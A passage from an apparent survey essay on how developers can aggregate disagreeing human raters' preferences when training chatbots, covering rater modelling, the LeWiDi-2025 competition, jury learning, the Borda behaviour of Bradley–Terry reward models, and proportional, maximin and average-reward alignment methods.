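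A model like this needs a lot of data. This one had 67 parameters, and Ahlstrom-Vij cites a rule of thumb of at least ten people per parameter, which means at least 670 people. The survey had 1,467 usable responses to the same question. A preference dataset with ten raters per comparison has too few to fit such a model for each comparison, but it might have enough for a broad category, such as answers about tax policy.

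The model also had a single coefficient for knowledge, so it moved everyone toward Remain. If learning more would push group A toward X and group B toward Y, such a model could not capture the difference. Estimating a separate effect for each group would fix this, but would require enough informed and uninformed people in every group.

The choice of knowledge test matters as well. Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, found that specific facts, such as whether crime was rising or how much the US spent on foreign aid, changed many Americans' political views. Tests of general political knowledge didn't adequately capture this effect. A rater's overall score on gold items may likewise be a poor guide to whether they know the fact that matters for a particular comparison.

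### Does the model measure the effect of knowledge?

Enlightened-preference voting, which Brennan also calls a "simulated oracle", is meant to avoid the demographic objection by holding each person's demographics fixed. Ingham and Wiens reply that selection bias remains, because people with identical demographics can differ in traits such as partisanship. If partisans learn more about politics, the model's estimate of the effect of knowledge would include the effect of partisanship.

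Ahlstrom-Vij answers a similar worry from Estlund by arguing that critics should either name a missing variable, so that researchers can add it, or accept that no voting system is certain to be free of bias. This is a fair reply to someone who objects only that an unknown bias might exist, but it is less convincing against Ingham and Wiens, who name plausible causes that are hard to measure.

Researchers can also disagree about whether to add a variable. When Ahlstrom-Vij included a measure of authoritarian attitudes in the referendum model, the estimated effect of knowledge fell from 5.1 points to 2.5. Ahlstrom-Vij prefers to leave such attitudes out, because learning more might make people less authoritarian. But if authoritarian attitudes affect how much people learn, leaving them out exaggerates the effect of knowledge. The survey alone isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

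An experiment can avoid much of this problem, and Gilens used randomised experiments as well as surveys. A developer could show a randomly chosen half of the raters a fact-check of both responses and compare their choices with those of the other half. Any systematic difference would come from the fact-check rather than from other ways in which people who already knew the facts differ from those who didn't.

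### Answers that people never gave

Even an accurate model would attribute to people preferences they never expressed. If a rater chose X but the model assigns a 70% probability that they prefer Y, one can object that the developer is no longer listening to that rater.

Ahlstrom-Vij replies that people's real preferences are the ones they would have if informed. Suppose someone supports a cut in immigration only because they believe it will help the economy, then learns that it will do the opposite. They would probably regret their choice more than they would regret a stranger making the same mistake. Ahlstrom-Vij takes this difference as evidence that they had acted against what they really wanted.

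The argument is strongest when a choice depends on a factual mistake. A rater who picked a response because they believed its false claim about a drug may well say afterwards that they didn't want that response. Someone who prefers blunt replies has made no such mistake, so finding that high test scores are linked to a preference for gentle replies doesn't justify changing their vote.

Regret also shows only that a person's vote can differ from their informed preference. It doesn't show that the model has found that preference, since the model infers it from other people's answers. In *The Demographic Objection to Democracy*, Brennan proposes publishing the raw votes so that newspapers and political scientists can check the calculations. A developer could likewise publish raters' original choices alongside the adjusted ones. Outsiders could then check the calculation, but they still wouldn't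 know whether the raters accept the result.

Ahlstrom-Vij also answers the charge of paternalism, arguing that voting affects other people and so deserves less protection from interference than private choices such as whom to marry. This argument applies to raters whose judgements shape a chatbot that millions of people use, but much less to someone choosing how a personal assistant should speak to them.

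Developers can show raters the relevant facts and ask them again, which would be expensive in a national election. The new answer would be the rater's own, so developers would not need to infer it from the answers of similar people. Althaus doubts that briefly giving people information can make them fully informed, because interpreting new facts takes background knowledge that builds up over years. That limitation is serious for complicated political questions, but much less so when the only fact raters lack is whether a response gives the right dose.

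## Modelling individual raters and predicting label distributions

A developer can also postpone combining the votes by training a model to predict how each rater would answer a new item. Another option is to train the model to predict the soft label directly, without tracking who voted for what. Both approaches keep disagreement that a hard label would discard, but the developer still has to turn the predictions into a decision.

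### Predicting how one rater would answer

In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) compared several ways of modelling individual raters with BERT, a small language model that converts text into a list of numbers. The ensemble approach trains a separate copy of BERT on each rater's labels. The multi-task approach shares one copy among all the raters and gives each of them a small output layer of their own, called a head. With $v_{ij}$ for rater $i$'s vote on item $x_j$, the loss is

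$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(i,j)} \log P_i(v_{ij}\mid x_j)$$

The sum covers only the votes that raters cast. Training on each vote updates both that rater's head and the shared part of the model, so raters with few labels benefit from everyone else's labels. For preference data, the equivalent would be to replace the single reward function $r(x,y)$ with a function $r_i(x,y)$ for each rater.

The researchers tested the multi-task model on 27,665 social media posts that 18 raters had labelled as hateful or not, with about three raters per post. To compare it with ordinary training, they took a majority vote over its 18 predicted answers. The multi-task model had an F1 score of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels and 53.5 for the ensemble. It took 22 minutes to train, about two minutes longer than the majority-label model. The ensemble took 158 minutes.

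The gain may arise because majority labels can be inconsistent. If most raters of one post find a phrase hateful, but most raters of another post don't, the same phrase gets opposite labels. Each rater's own labels may be more consistent.

Separate heads work poorly for raters with few labels. In a second dataset, about emotions, 29 of the 82 raters had labelled fewer than 1,000 posts, and some had never applied a particular emotion label in the training data. The multi-task model scored higher than the model trained on majority labels on only two of six emotions. After the researchers removed those 29 raters, it scored higher on four, though the ranges of scores still largely overlapped.

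Rater embeddings need less data. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a rater. The model learns it from the rater's votes and combines it with the text in one shared network. *Beyond Consensus* notes that this approach can handle thousands of raters with few labels each.

A large language model can also predict a rater's answers from examples in its prompt. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, gave the model ten of a rater's past answers and asked it to predict the next one, with no further training. Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, first trained the model on the task, then fitted as many of the rater's past answers into the prompt as possible.

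### Predicting the spread of answers

A distribution model takes only the item as input, while an individual model also takes information about the rater. A distribution model is usually trained with cross-entropy, which is the soft-label loss from earlier with the model's predicted share for X in place of $\sigma(h)$. A model trained on each vote separately, without information about who cast it, has the same loss and so is also a distribution model.

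Cross-entropy is awkward as a test score because a perfect prediction scores 0.69 on an evenly split item and 0 on a unanimous one. Researchers therefore often measure the distance between the predicted and actual distributions instead. In this invented example, ten raters score a response's offensiveness from 1 to 5, and two models predict the distribution of scores.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
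|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual ratings | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Model P | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Model Q | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |

The Manhattan distance adds up the differences in each column. It is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 for both models, although P is clearly closer. The Wasserstein distance also counts how far the misplaced ratings have to move:

$$W = \sum_n \big|F_{\text{actual}}(n) - F_{\text{predicted}}(n)\big|$$

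where $F(n)$ is the share of ratings at or below $n$. For P, 40% of the ratings have to move one step, so the distance is 0.4. For Q they have to move three steps, so it is 1.2. When there are only two possible answers, the Wasserstein distance is always half the Manhattan distance, so the choice matters only if raters also say how strongly they prefer a response.

Some developers only want to know which items are contested. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) found that training a model to predict the variance of the ratings directly gave smaller errors than predicting the whole distribution and calculating the variance from it. On offensive language, the correlation between predicted and actual variance was still only about 0.39.

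Small samples make all these scores hard to interpret. If 70% of people would choose X but only five raters judge the item, a model that correctly predicts 70% will still have an average Manhattan distance of about 0.35 from the raters' actual votes. Ignatev and colleagues also warn that models can score worse on such tests for producing smoother and more plausible distributions.

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, measured how many labels per item a distribution model needs, using a dataset with 100 judgements per item. Training on about ten labels per item was nearly enough to match the overall distributions, but identifying which items people disagreed about took 20 to 50 labels. HH and PRISM have one rater per prompt, so a distribution model could learn from them only by combining votes on similar prompts.

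### The LeWiDi-2025 competition

LeWiDi (Learning With Disagreements) is a series of competitions in which research teams predict human disagreement on the same data. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports the third edition, to which fifteen teams submitted predictions. Task A was to predict each item's soft label, and Task B was to predict each rater's answer.

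The four datasets covered sarcasm, irony in nine languages, whether two questions mean the same thing, and inference (whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither). The table shows the three highest-ranked systems and a baseline that gives the same prediction for every item. Lower numbers are better.

| | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
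| Possible answers | 1 to 6 | yes or no | −5 to 5 | three labels |
| Items | 7,036 | 18,778 | 500 | 500 |
| Raters | 872 | 506 | 4 | 4 |
| **Task A: distance from the soft label** | | | | |
| Opt-ICL | 0.75 | 0.42 | 1.20 | 0.45 |
| DeMeVa | 0.79 | 0.47 | 1.12 | 0.38 |
| twinhter | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| Most frequent answer or distribution | 1.17 | 0.52 | 3.23 | 0.60 |
| **Task B: error on individual answers** | | | | |
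| Opt-ICL | 16% | 29% | 12% | 27% |
| DeMeVa | 17% | 30% | 13% | 23% |
| twinhter | 23% | 32% | 8% | 12% |
| Most frequent answer or distribution | 24% | 32% | 36% | 35% |

Task A scores use the Wasserstein distance for sarcasm and paraphrase and a version of the Manhattan distance for the other two, so they are not comparable across all columns. For the two graded scales, the Task B error is the average distance between the predicted answer and the rater's answer, as a percentage of the scale's range.

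The irony dataset is the most like preference data, with two possible answers, hundreds of raters and about five votes per item. Predicting individual raters' answers barely worked on it. Opt-ICL got 28.9% of the answers wrong, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most frequent answer, and no other team was significantly better than that baseline. Results were much better on the datasets where the same four people had judged every item. Those raters had also explained their answers in writing, and all three leading systems used the explanations. Preference datasets rarely include them.

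All three systems produced their soft labels by predicting individual answers and then combining them. Leonardelli and colleagues take this as a sign that understanding raters improves predictions overall. But on irony, PromotionGo predicted the distribution directly, without information about raters, and tied for first place with a distance of 0.43. Ignatev and colleagues also trained a small model to predict the sarcasm distributions directly, and its distance of 0.80 was almost the same as the 0.79 they got by prompting GPT-4o with each rater's past answers. But on the paraphrase data, predicting individuals was clearly better, with a distance of 1.12 compared with 1.56 for direct prediction.

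The individual approach also had the advantage that teams knew which raters had judged each test item, so they could predict those raters' votes. Developers may not have this advantage in practice, because there is no such list when they want to know what a population thinks.

Combining individual predictions can also hide disagreement. Ignatev and colleagues found that their models often predicted unanimity on items that looked straightforward but had divided the raters. This may be partly because their method used only each rater's most likely answer. If ten raters each have a 60% chance of choosing X, the method predicts X for all ten, giving a soft label of 100% X. Averaging the probabilities would give 60%.

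Models of individual raters are also less useful when people disagree because an item is difficult. Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026) compared these models with ones that predict label distributions. They used a task about how sentences relate to each other, where disagreement often comes from the task's complexity rather than ideology. Existing models of individual raters did poorly unless the researchers reduced the ambiguity, while distribution models gave more stable predictions.

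### Do demographics help once the rater is known?

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 to predict individual ratings in five datasets with a total of 2,614 raters. They gave it the kind of output layer that reward models use. Some versions were given only the text, while others were also given the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), the rater's ID number, or both.

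For raters who also appeared in the training data, demographics improved the predictions somewhat and ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID numbers did not improve the predictions substantially further. For new raters, predictions that used demographics were hardly better than those based on the text alone.

Among the familiar raters, demographics produced the largest gains for people whose combination of traits nobody else shared, and no consistent gain for people with common combinations. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her as an ID number would, so the model can learn her habits without learning anything about Hispanic women in general.

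ID numbers also helped the model predict the spread of ratings on contested texts. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that demographic traits explain little of the variation between people judging the same text.

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) argue in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* that demographics matter more when a model combines many traits. On hate speech, their model had an F1 score of 0.73 for individual labels, compared with 0.61 for a model with a separate head for each rater. On toxic comments, the scores were 0.65 and 0.54. They point out that most raters had too few labels to train a head properly.

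These results don't contradict Orlikowski and colleagues' explanation. All but one of the 2,316 hate speech raters appeared in the training data, so unusual combinations of traits could again have identified individual raters. In the toxicity data, about a third of the test raters had not appeared in training, so their heads were untrained. None of the five models compared used rater embeddings, which would have been a stronger alternative.

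The number of labels per rater may explain some of the conflicting results. In *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), raters labelled 20 texts each on average, and adding their ID numbers to demographics increased the average error on individual ratings from 0.77 to 0.85. Adding raters' survey answers reduced it to 0.69. Raters in Orlikowski and colleagues' datasets had labelled at least 40 texts on average, which gave the model more to learn from. But this can't be the whole explanation, because ID numbers also helped in the jury learning project described below, where most raters had labelled about 20 comments.

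*When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026) found larger gains from demographics when the training set was bigger, when the test items were more contested than the training items, and when the same combinations of traits appeared in the training and test data.

### DEM-MoE and DiADEM

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) introduced DEM-MoE, a model that contains several small networks called experts. The model combines the text with embeddings of the rater and of their demographic traits, uses the result to choose two or three experts, and predicts the rating from a weighted sum of their outputs. Raters from similar groups can therefore share an expert, while the rater embedding allows for individual differences.

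The researchers compared DEM-MoE with five other models on ratings of toxicity, offensiveness, politeness, chatbot safety and doctors' communication with patients. On toxicity, it had the lowest error in every demographic group. It also did well on offensiveness and doctors' communication, but it was worse than a fine-tuned Llama model on safety, where demographics predicted little.

The toxicity result is the most interesting because rater overlap between the training and test data was only 40%, compared with 85% to 92% in the other datasets. The model may therefore have learned something about groups that applies to new people. Reporting results separately for new and familiar raters would test this more directly.

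The result for doctors' communication is harder to interpret because demographics could identify most of the raters. The 589 raters had 478 different combinations of traits, so at least 367 of them had a combination nobody else shared.

*Learning Who Disagrees* (Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2026) presents DiADEM, a model that learns an importance weight for each demographic trait. Its loss also penalises predicting the wrong amount of disagreement on an item. On the DICES safety ratings, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was 0.75, and the model predicted 73% of individual ratings correctly.

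Race and age had the largest importance weights on both DICES and a dataset about political offence. This is compatible with Xu and colleagues' finding that demographics predicted little about safety ratings. Importance weights compare traits with one another, so a trait can have the largest weight and still predict little.

| | DEM-MoE | DiADEM |
|---|---|---|
| How it uses demographics | Chooses experts based partly on the rater's traits | Learns how much each trait matters |
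| What it was designed to capture | Patterns shared by members of a group | Which traits predict disagreement, and how much raters disagree |
| Main result | Lowest error in every group on toxicity | Correlation of 0.75 with actual disagreement on DICES |
| Main uncertainty | Whether the gains come from demographics or from recognising raters | Whether a large importance weight means a large effect |

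Asking a language model to answer as a member of a group missing from the rater pool is a poor substitute for recruiting people. Xu and colleagues tried this with four models. For politeness and doctors' communication, all four had larger errors than predicting the average rating every time. Adding these synthetic ratings to DEM-MoE's training data helped on some datasets but not others.

### Choosing a jury

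After predicting each rater's judgement, a developer still has to decide how much each one counts. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes this choice explicit. The user specifies a jury, such as six women and six men, and the system fills the seats with randomly chosen raters who fit the description. It predicts each juror's judgement of the item and combines the predictions. It then repeats this with many other juries of the same composition and reports the median result.

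In the ten-rater pool, suppose the system predicts everyone's vote on the tied comparison perfectly. Five of the eight A raters choose X, and both B raters choose Y. With five seats, the outcome depends on how many go to each group:

| Seats for group A | Seats for group B | Juries that choose X |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 82% |
| 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 18% |

Giving A four seats and B one matches the rater pool and reproduces the tie, while giving A three seats and B two matches the population and favours Y.

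Gordon and colleagues trained their system on 107,620 social media comments with ratings from 17,280 people. On a scale from 0 to 4, its average error in predicting a person's rating was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a model that gave one prediction for everyone. They then asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries. Non-White people's share of the seats was 2.9 times their share of the dataset, and non-binary people's share was 31.5 times theirs. These juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments.

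That figure shows that the choice of jury matters, but it doesn't show that the new verdicts were better. A different group of moderators might have chosen different juries, and the people affected by the verdicts had no say in the choice.

The composition can also vary with the topic. In one of Gordon and colleagues' examples, a news site reserves four seats for women when an article is about women's issues. This is a simple version of Brighouse and Fleurbaey's weighting by stakes.

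*When the Majority is Wrong* uses two models. The first predicts which group a potentially offensive text targets, and the second predicts how members of that group would rate it. Raters outside that group effectively get a weight of zero. This is reasonable if only the targeted group has a stake in the decision, but it depends on identifying the right group. When the first model missed a targeted group, the text was most often about race (33% of misses) or religion (23%).

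*A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) weights groups by what it calls epistemic authority. That term implies a claim about competence, so a developer who relies on it needs evidence that the groups given more weight are more accurate, which weighting by stakes doesn't require.

Distribution models involve the same choice, but it is easier to overlook. On the 20 comparisons that split groups A and B, even a perfectly accurate model of the pool's unweighted votes would predict 26% for B's answer, not the population's 42%. The developer can correct this by post-stratifying the votes before training, but has to retrain the model to change the group weights.

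With an individual model, the developer can apply the weights afterwards:

$$\hat p(\text{X}) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,P_i(\text{X})}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The developer can then use the same predictions to produce results for several populations and see which raters each choice overrules. They can also weight the predicted votes by competence, as Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest doing with MACE. MACE would penalise group B's predicted dissent just as it penalises real dissent, unless the developer ran it separately within each group, as NUTMEG effectively does.

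### New people and privacy

Modelling an individual rater takes several judgements from that person. In PRISM, the median rater gave 19 comparisons, which is probably too few to train a separate head. Community Alignment's median of 67 is more promising. But LeWiDi and the other experiments here used ratings or labels of texts, so they don't show how many comparisons a model needs to learn someone's taste in chatbot responses.

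Most of a chatbot's users have never rated anything. LeWiDi didn't test this situation because every rater in its test data also appeared in its training data. Orlikowski and colleagues tested it and found that knowing a new person's demographics barely helped predict their ratings. A developer could instead ask new users to judge a few examples and add their answers to the prompt. This wouldn't require retraining, but users would have to spend time on the examples.

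Collecting this information also creates a privacy risk. The traits used to distinguish raters in a model could help someone identify them, even if the dataset contains no names. In the data on doctors' communication, the traits included how often people had visited a healthcare provider and how much they trusted doctors. A developer can reduce the risk by recording only broad groups, but then the model can't learn differences between raters in the same group.

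### Careless answers learned as opinions

A model of an individual rater learns that rater's habits, whether or not they reflect an opinion. A rater who marks every response as safe is very easy to predict, so including them can make the model look more accurate. The developer might then include this careless rater on a jury. Distribution models have a milder version of the problem. If 90% of careful raters choose X but 15% of the pool picks between the two options at random, the expected soft label for X falls to 84%.

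This can easily happen, as it did with the DICES-350 safety data. Orlikowski and colleagues left out the 19 raters labelled as spammers, but Xu and colleagues kept them, so DEM-MoE was also trained to predict the spammers' answers. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes disagreement is meaningful, and suggest checking whether each rater answers consistently.

The developer should use repeated items and easy gold items to check for careless raters before training, because a model's accuracy in predicting a rater's answers is not evidence that the rater read the question.

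## How training turns disagreement into one model's behaviour

Developers usually use the weighted votes to train a single chatbot, and fair weights don't guarantee that its answers will be balanced. In the ten-rater example, post-stratification gives group B 40% of the weight, but with hard labels and enough raters, B's answer still loses all 20 comparisons on which the groups prefer opposite answers. Soft labels record the 42% support for B's answer, but the trained chatbot can still always give the other answer.

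### From scores to answers

A reward model that fits this soft label scores A's answer $\log(0.58/0.42) = 0.32$ higher than B's. A chatbot trained only to get the highest score would give A's answer every time. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from a frozen reference copy. If the penalty has strength $\beta$, the best chatbot gives response $y$ with a probability proportional to

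$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the reference copy's probability of giving it. Suppose the reference copy gives both answers equally often. With $\beta = 1$, the chatbot gives A's answer 58% of the time, which matches the votes. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common choice in DPO, it gives A's answer 96% of the time. If the developer also turns off random sampling, so that the chatbot always gives its most likely response, A's answer appears every time at either setting.

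Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that without the penalty, a majority of 51% produces the same behaviour as a majority of 99%. A tiny change in a close vote can switch the chatbot from always giving one answer to always giving the other.

### What the Bradley–Terry model estimates when raters differ

With two responses, a Bradley–Terry reward model learns the share of people who prefer each one. With three or more, there may be no set of scores that matches every vote share, so the model can only approximate them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the resulting scores rank responses by Borda count, which is the share of people who prefer a response to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

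Suppose group A is 60% of the population and ranks three responses X, Y, Z, while group B ranks them Y, Z, X. If raters compare every pair equally often, the results are as follows.

| | Preferred to X | Preferred to Y | Preferred to Z | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Y | 40% | | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| Z | 40% | 0% | | 20% | −1.24 |

When the loss reaches its minimum, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the responses in the same order as the Borda counts.

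Y comes first even though 60% of people prefer X to Y. The fitted scores imply that 58% prefer Y to X, when the true figure is 40%. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), an alternative that looks for a policy no other policy can beat in head-to-head votes, would always choose X. The Borda result isn't obviously worse, since Y is B's favourite and A's second choice, while X is B's last choice. But developers who use the Bradley–Terry model are using the Borda rule, whether or not they intend to.

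Y leads because it wins every comparison with Z. If Z makes up less than a fifth of the responses sampled for comparison, X comes first instead, even though nobody's preferences have changed. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show that DPO has the same problem even with unlimited data. They estimated people's preferences on 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option was sampled could alter the Borda ranking on 306 questions, and the top option on 136 of them.

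The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If members of group A falsely choose Z over Y, Y's count falls while X's stays the same. Just over a third of the group would have to do this to put X first.

The Borda count also doesn't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot that learns mainly from high-income students, who would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which is slightly more convenient for most users but a serious loss to those who need the money. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from anonymous comparisons, because a comparison doesn't show how much the choice matters to the person making it.

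Giving raters different instructions can have the same effect as choosing raters with different tastes. In Anthropic's HH data, raters judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness data.

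Their remedy is to predict a range of possible scores for each response and rank responses by a score near the bottom of that range. The better of their two versions cut the 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Applied to differences between raters, this method would work somewhat like a veto. It could protect a minority from a response it finds harmful, but could also let a small group block a response that nearly everyone else prefers.

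### Answering in proportion to support

Kim and colleagues propose that a chatbot should give each response roughly as often as people rank it first. Their method satisfies four axioms, or formal requirements:

- **Monotonicity:** if a response moves up in people's rankings, the chatbot doesn't give it less often.
- **Pareto efficiency:** if everyone prefers one response to another, the chatbot favours it.
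- **Population-proportional alignment:** the probability of each response is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the share of people who rank it first. A value of 1 means exact proportionality.
- **Population-bounded manipulability:** a group's size limits how often it can get its favourite response by lying.

Standard RLHF and NLHF both fail the last two.

The method doesn't need group labels or rater identities. Anyone who ranks X first must prefer X to every other response, so the share who rank it first can't be larger than X's lowest share in any pairing. Kim and colleagues calculate this upper limit for each response and divide by the total:

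$$u_i = \min_{j \neq i} P(i \text{ beats } j), \qquad \pi(i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_k u_k}$$

In the example above, the limits are 60% for X, 40% for Y and 0% for Z. They add up to 100%, so the chatbot gives X and Y in exact proportion to the sizes of the two groups. The lie that helped A under the Borda count would now hurt A. If all of A's members chose Z over Y, Z's limit would rise to 40% and X's probability would fall from 60% to 43%.

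The inferred shares can also be wrong. Suppose A ranks X first, a compromise M second and Y last, while B has the opposite order. Nobody ranks M first, but its limit is 40%, so the chatbot gives it 29% of the time. Anonymous comparisons can't distinguish this population from a different one that could produce the same votes. In that population, 40% rank the responses X, Y, M, another 20% rank them X, M, Y, and the remaining 40% rank them M, Y, X, so M is the first choice of 40% and nobody ranks Y first.

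Under a proportional rule, if the groups want opposite answers, members of A, the majority, get theirs 60% of the time instead of always. Because the chatbot has no information about who is asking, it sometimes gives each group the other's answer, and the share of users who get what they want falls from 60% to $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee proportionality and also always choose a response that beats every other by majority vote. Their method has an adjustable setting that trades one off against the other.

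A group that lies can't push its favourite above halfway between the group's true share and 100%. The limit is 70% for a group of 40% and still 52.5% for a group of 5%, so this guarantee alone gives little protection against a small group whose favourite is also popular with others.

Sending more raters is a simpler way to gain influence, because the method reproduces the preferences of the rater pool, not those of the target population. With the unweighted ten-rater pool, the method would give B's answer 26% of the time on the split comparisons instead of 42%. Post-stratification could correct this, but it requires the group labels that the method was designed to do without.

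Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Standard RLHF's choice beat a randomly chosen film 78% of the time, but its $\alpha$ was 0 because it never recommended some people's favourites. The proportional version won 60% of the time and had an $\alpha$ of 0.49. A group gained 5.5 percentage points on average by lying under RLHF, and less than 0.1 under a nearly proportional setting.

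The results for language models were much weaker. In three tests with simulated raters, $\alpha$ was 0.54 for the proportional method and 0.52 for DPO on level of expertise, 0.14 for both on informativeness, and 0.75 for the proportional method and 0.80 for DPO on style. So far there is little evidence that the method makes a chatbot's answers more proportional.

### Raising the worst-served group's satisfaction

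Maximin training aims to raise the satisfaction of whichever group the chatbot serves worst, regardless of the group's size, and this aim has its own ethical justification. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) train a separate reward model for each group. They then repeatedly find the group whose model gives the chatbot's current responses the lowest average score and train the chatbot a little toward that group's preferences.

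One method infers groups of raters from their choices. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on the choices of the raters assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The developer has to know which rater made each choice and decide how many groups to look for.

The table shows what happens when A and B want opposite answers, assuming that getting the preferred answer is worth the same to everyone.

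| | How often the chatbot gives A's answer | A's members satisfied | B's members satisfied | All users satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the highest score | 100% | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Proportional | 60% | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Maximin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The maximin row would be the same if B were only 1% of the population, and the share of satisfied users would then fall from 99% to 50%. A few raters who vote alike could therefore gain a lot of influence if the method treats them as a separate group, whether they are a neglected minority or an organised campaign.

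Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, below the 50% expected by chance.

They then trained chatbots and measured how often each group would prefer the result to the original model. In one of three tests, training on the ten-to-one data gave win rates of 55% for the majority and 45% for the minority, while maximin training gave 57.5% and 60%. But the maximin reward models seem to have learned from equal numbers of raters in each group, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward model trained on equal numbers, which gave 56% and 52%.

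The majority lost nothing in that test, but both groups may have preferred the new chatbot because training improved its writing in general. The result therefore doesn't show that a chatbot can satisfy two groups that want opposite answers. The test also used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

Shirali and colleagues make a more basic objection: comparisons don't show which group is worst off. Suppose group A's reward model scores answer X at 1 and answer Y at 0, while group B's does the reverse. Maximin then gives each answer half the time. Adding 5 to both of B's scores changes none of the predicted choices, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between scores. But A now always has the lower score, so maximin always gives X. The developer needs some other way to put the groups' satisfaction on a common scale.

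### Aiming for the highest average reward

Shirali and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, only a weighted average of the groups' rewards avoids this problem. They recommend weighting everyone equally. Their example uses three groups of equal size with different preferences about summary length.

| | Group that wants long summaries | Group that wants short summaries | Group that slightly prefers medium | Average |
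|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |

Long and short summaries tie for the highest average score, but DPO ranks medium first, which Shirali and colleagues call "mediocrity promotion". DPO ranks medium only slightly higher, because people would choose it over either alternative only 50.3% of the time. Taking these scores at face value, maximin would also select medium, because a medium summary gives every group a score of 1, while a long one gives two groups 0. DPO's choice is a mistake only if the developer wants the highest average.

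Maximising the average can overrule a majority when a minority cares more, which would help the low-income students in the Pell Grant example. It doesn't help group B on the 20 split comparisons, where both groups feel equally strongly and A is larger.

A small group could also exploit the average by voting consistently. The Bradley–Terry model infers the strength of a preference from how reliably people choose the same response, so a disciplined campaign could look like a group with very strong feelings. A group that chooses Y 99% of the time has a score gap of $\log(0.99/0.01) = 4.6$, while one that chooses X 60% of the time has a gap of 0.41. If the first group is 10% of the population and the second is the other 90%, Y wins because the first group contributes 0.46 to the average and the second contributes 0.36. This is the log-odds formula used earlier for competence, but here it gives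 more weight to consistency instead of accuracy.

A developer can't learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons. Knowing which pairs of comparisons came from the same rater lets the developer estimate how much people differ and partly correct DPO. Shirali and colleagues give an exact method, which is to collect a label from every group on each comparison and train only on those where all the groups agree.

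Unanimous votes reveal the average of two groups' score gaps because people with strong preferences rarely choose the other response. Suppose one group's score gap favours X by 3 and another's favours Y by 1. Two raters, one from each group, both choose X 25.6% of the time and both choose Y 3.5% of the time. The ratio of these rates is 7.4, and its natural logarithm is 2, which is the sum of the two gaps (3 − 1). Half of that is the average gap, which favours X by 1.

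The drawback is that this discards a lot of data. With one rater from each group, A and B would agree on only 18% of the split comparisons, and only because one of them had departed from their group's usual answer. RGPO also gives contested comparisons less weight, but to reduce noise. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, no exact method of this direct kind can use the votes on which groups disagree.

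The researchers tested the method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B with three simulated groups that preferred responses of different lengths. The trained chatbot's ranking of two responses matched the true average 71.7% of the time, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. But the researchers kept drawing labels for each comparison until all three groups agreed, so the test didn't include the loss from throwing data away.

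A less wasteful approach is to train a reward model for each group, average the models' scores, and use the averages to relabel the data for DPO. This uses every vote, but the developer has to know which group each rater belongs to and train several models.

### Five ways of handling disagreement

Ali and colleagues also used the ratings from their study of group differences to compare several ways of handling disagreement. The 1,095 US and German participants each rated five responses on five qualities, including toxicity, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The 1,761 prompt–response pairs had an average of 3.1 raters each, and raters gave different scores in about 85% of cases.

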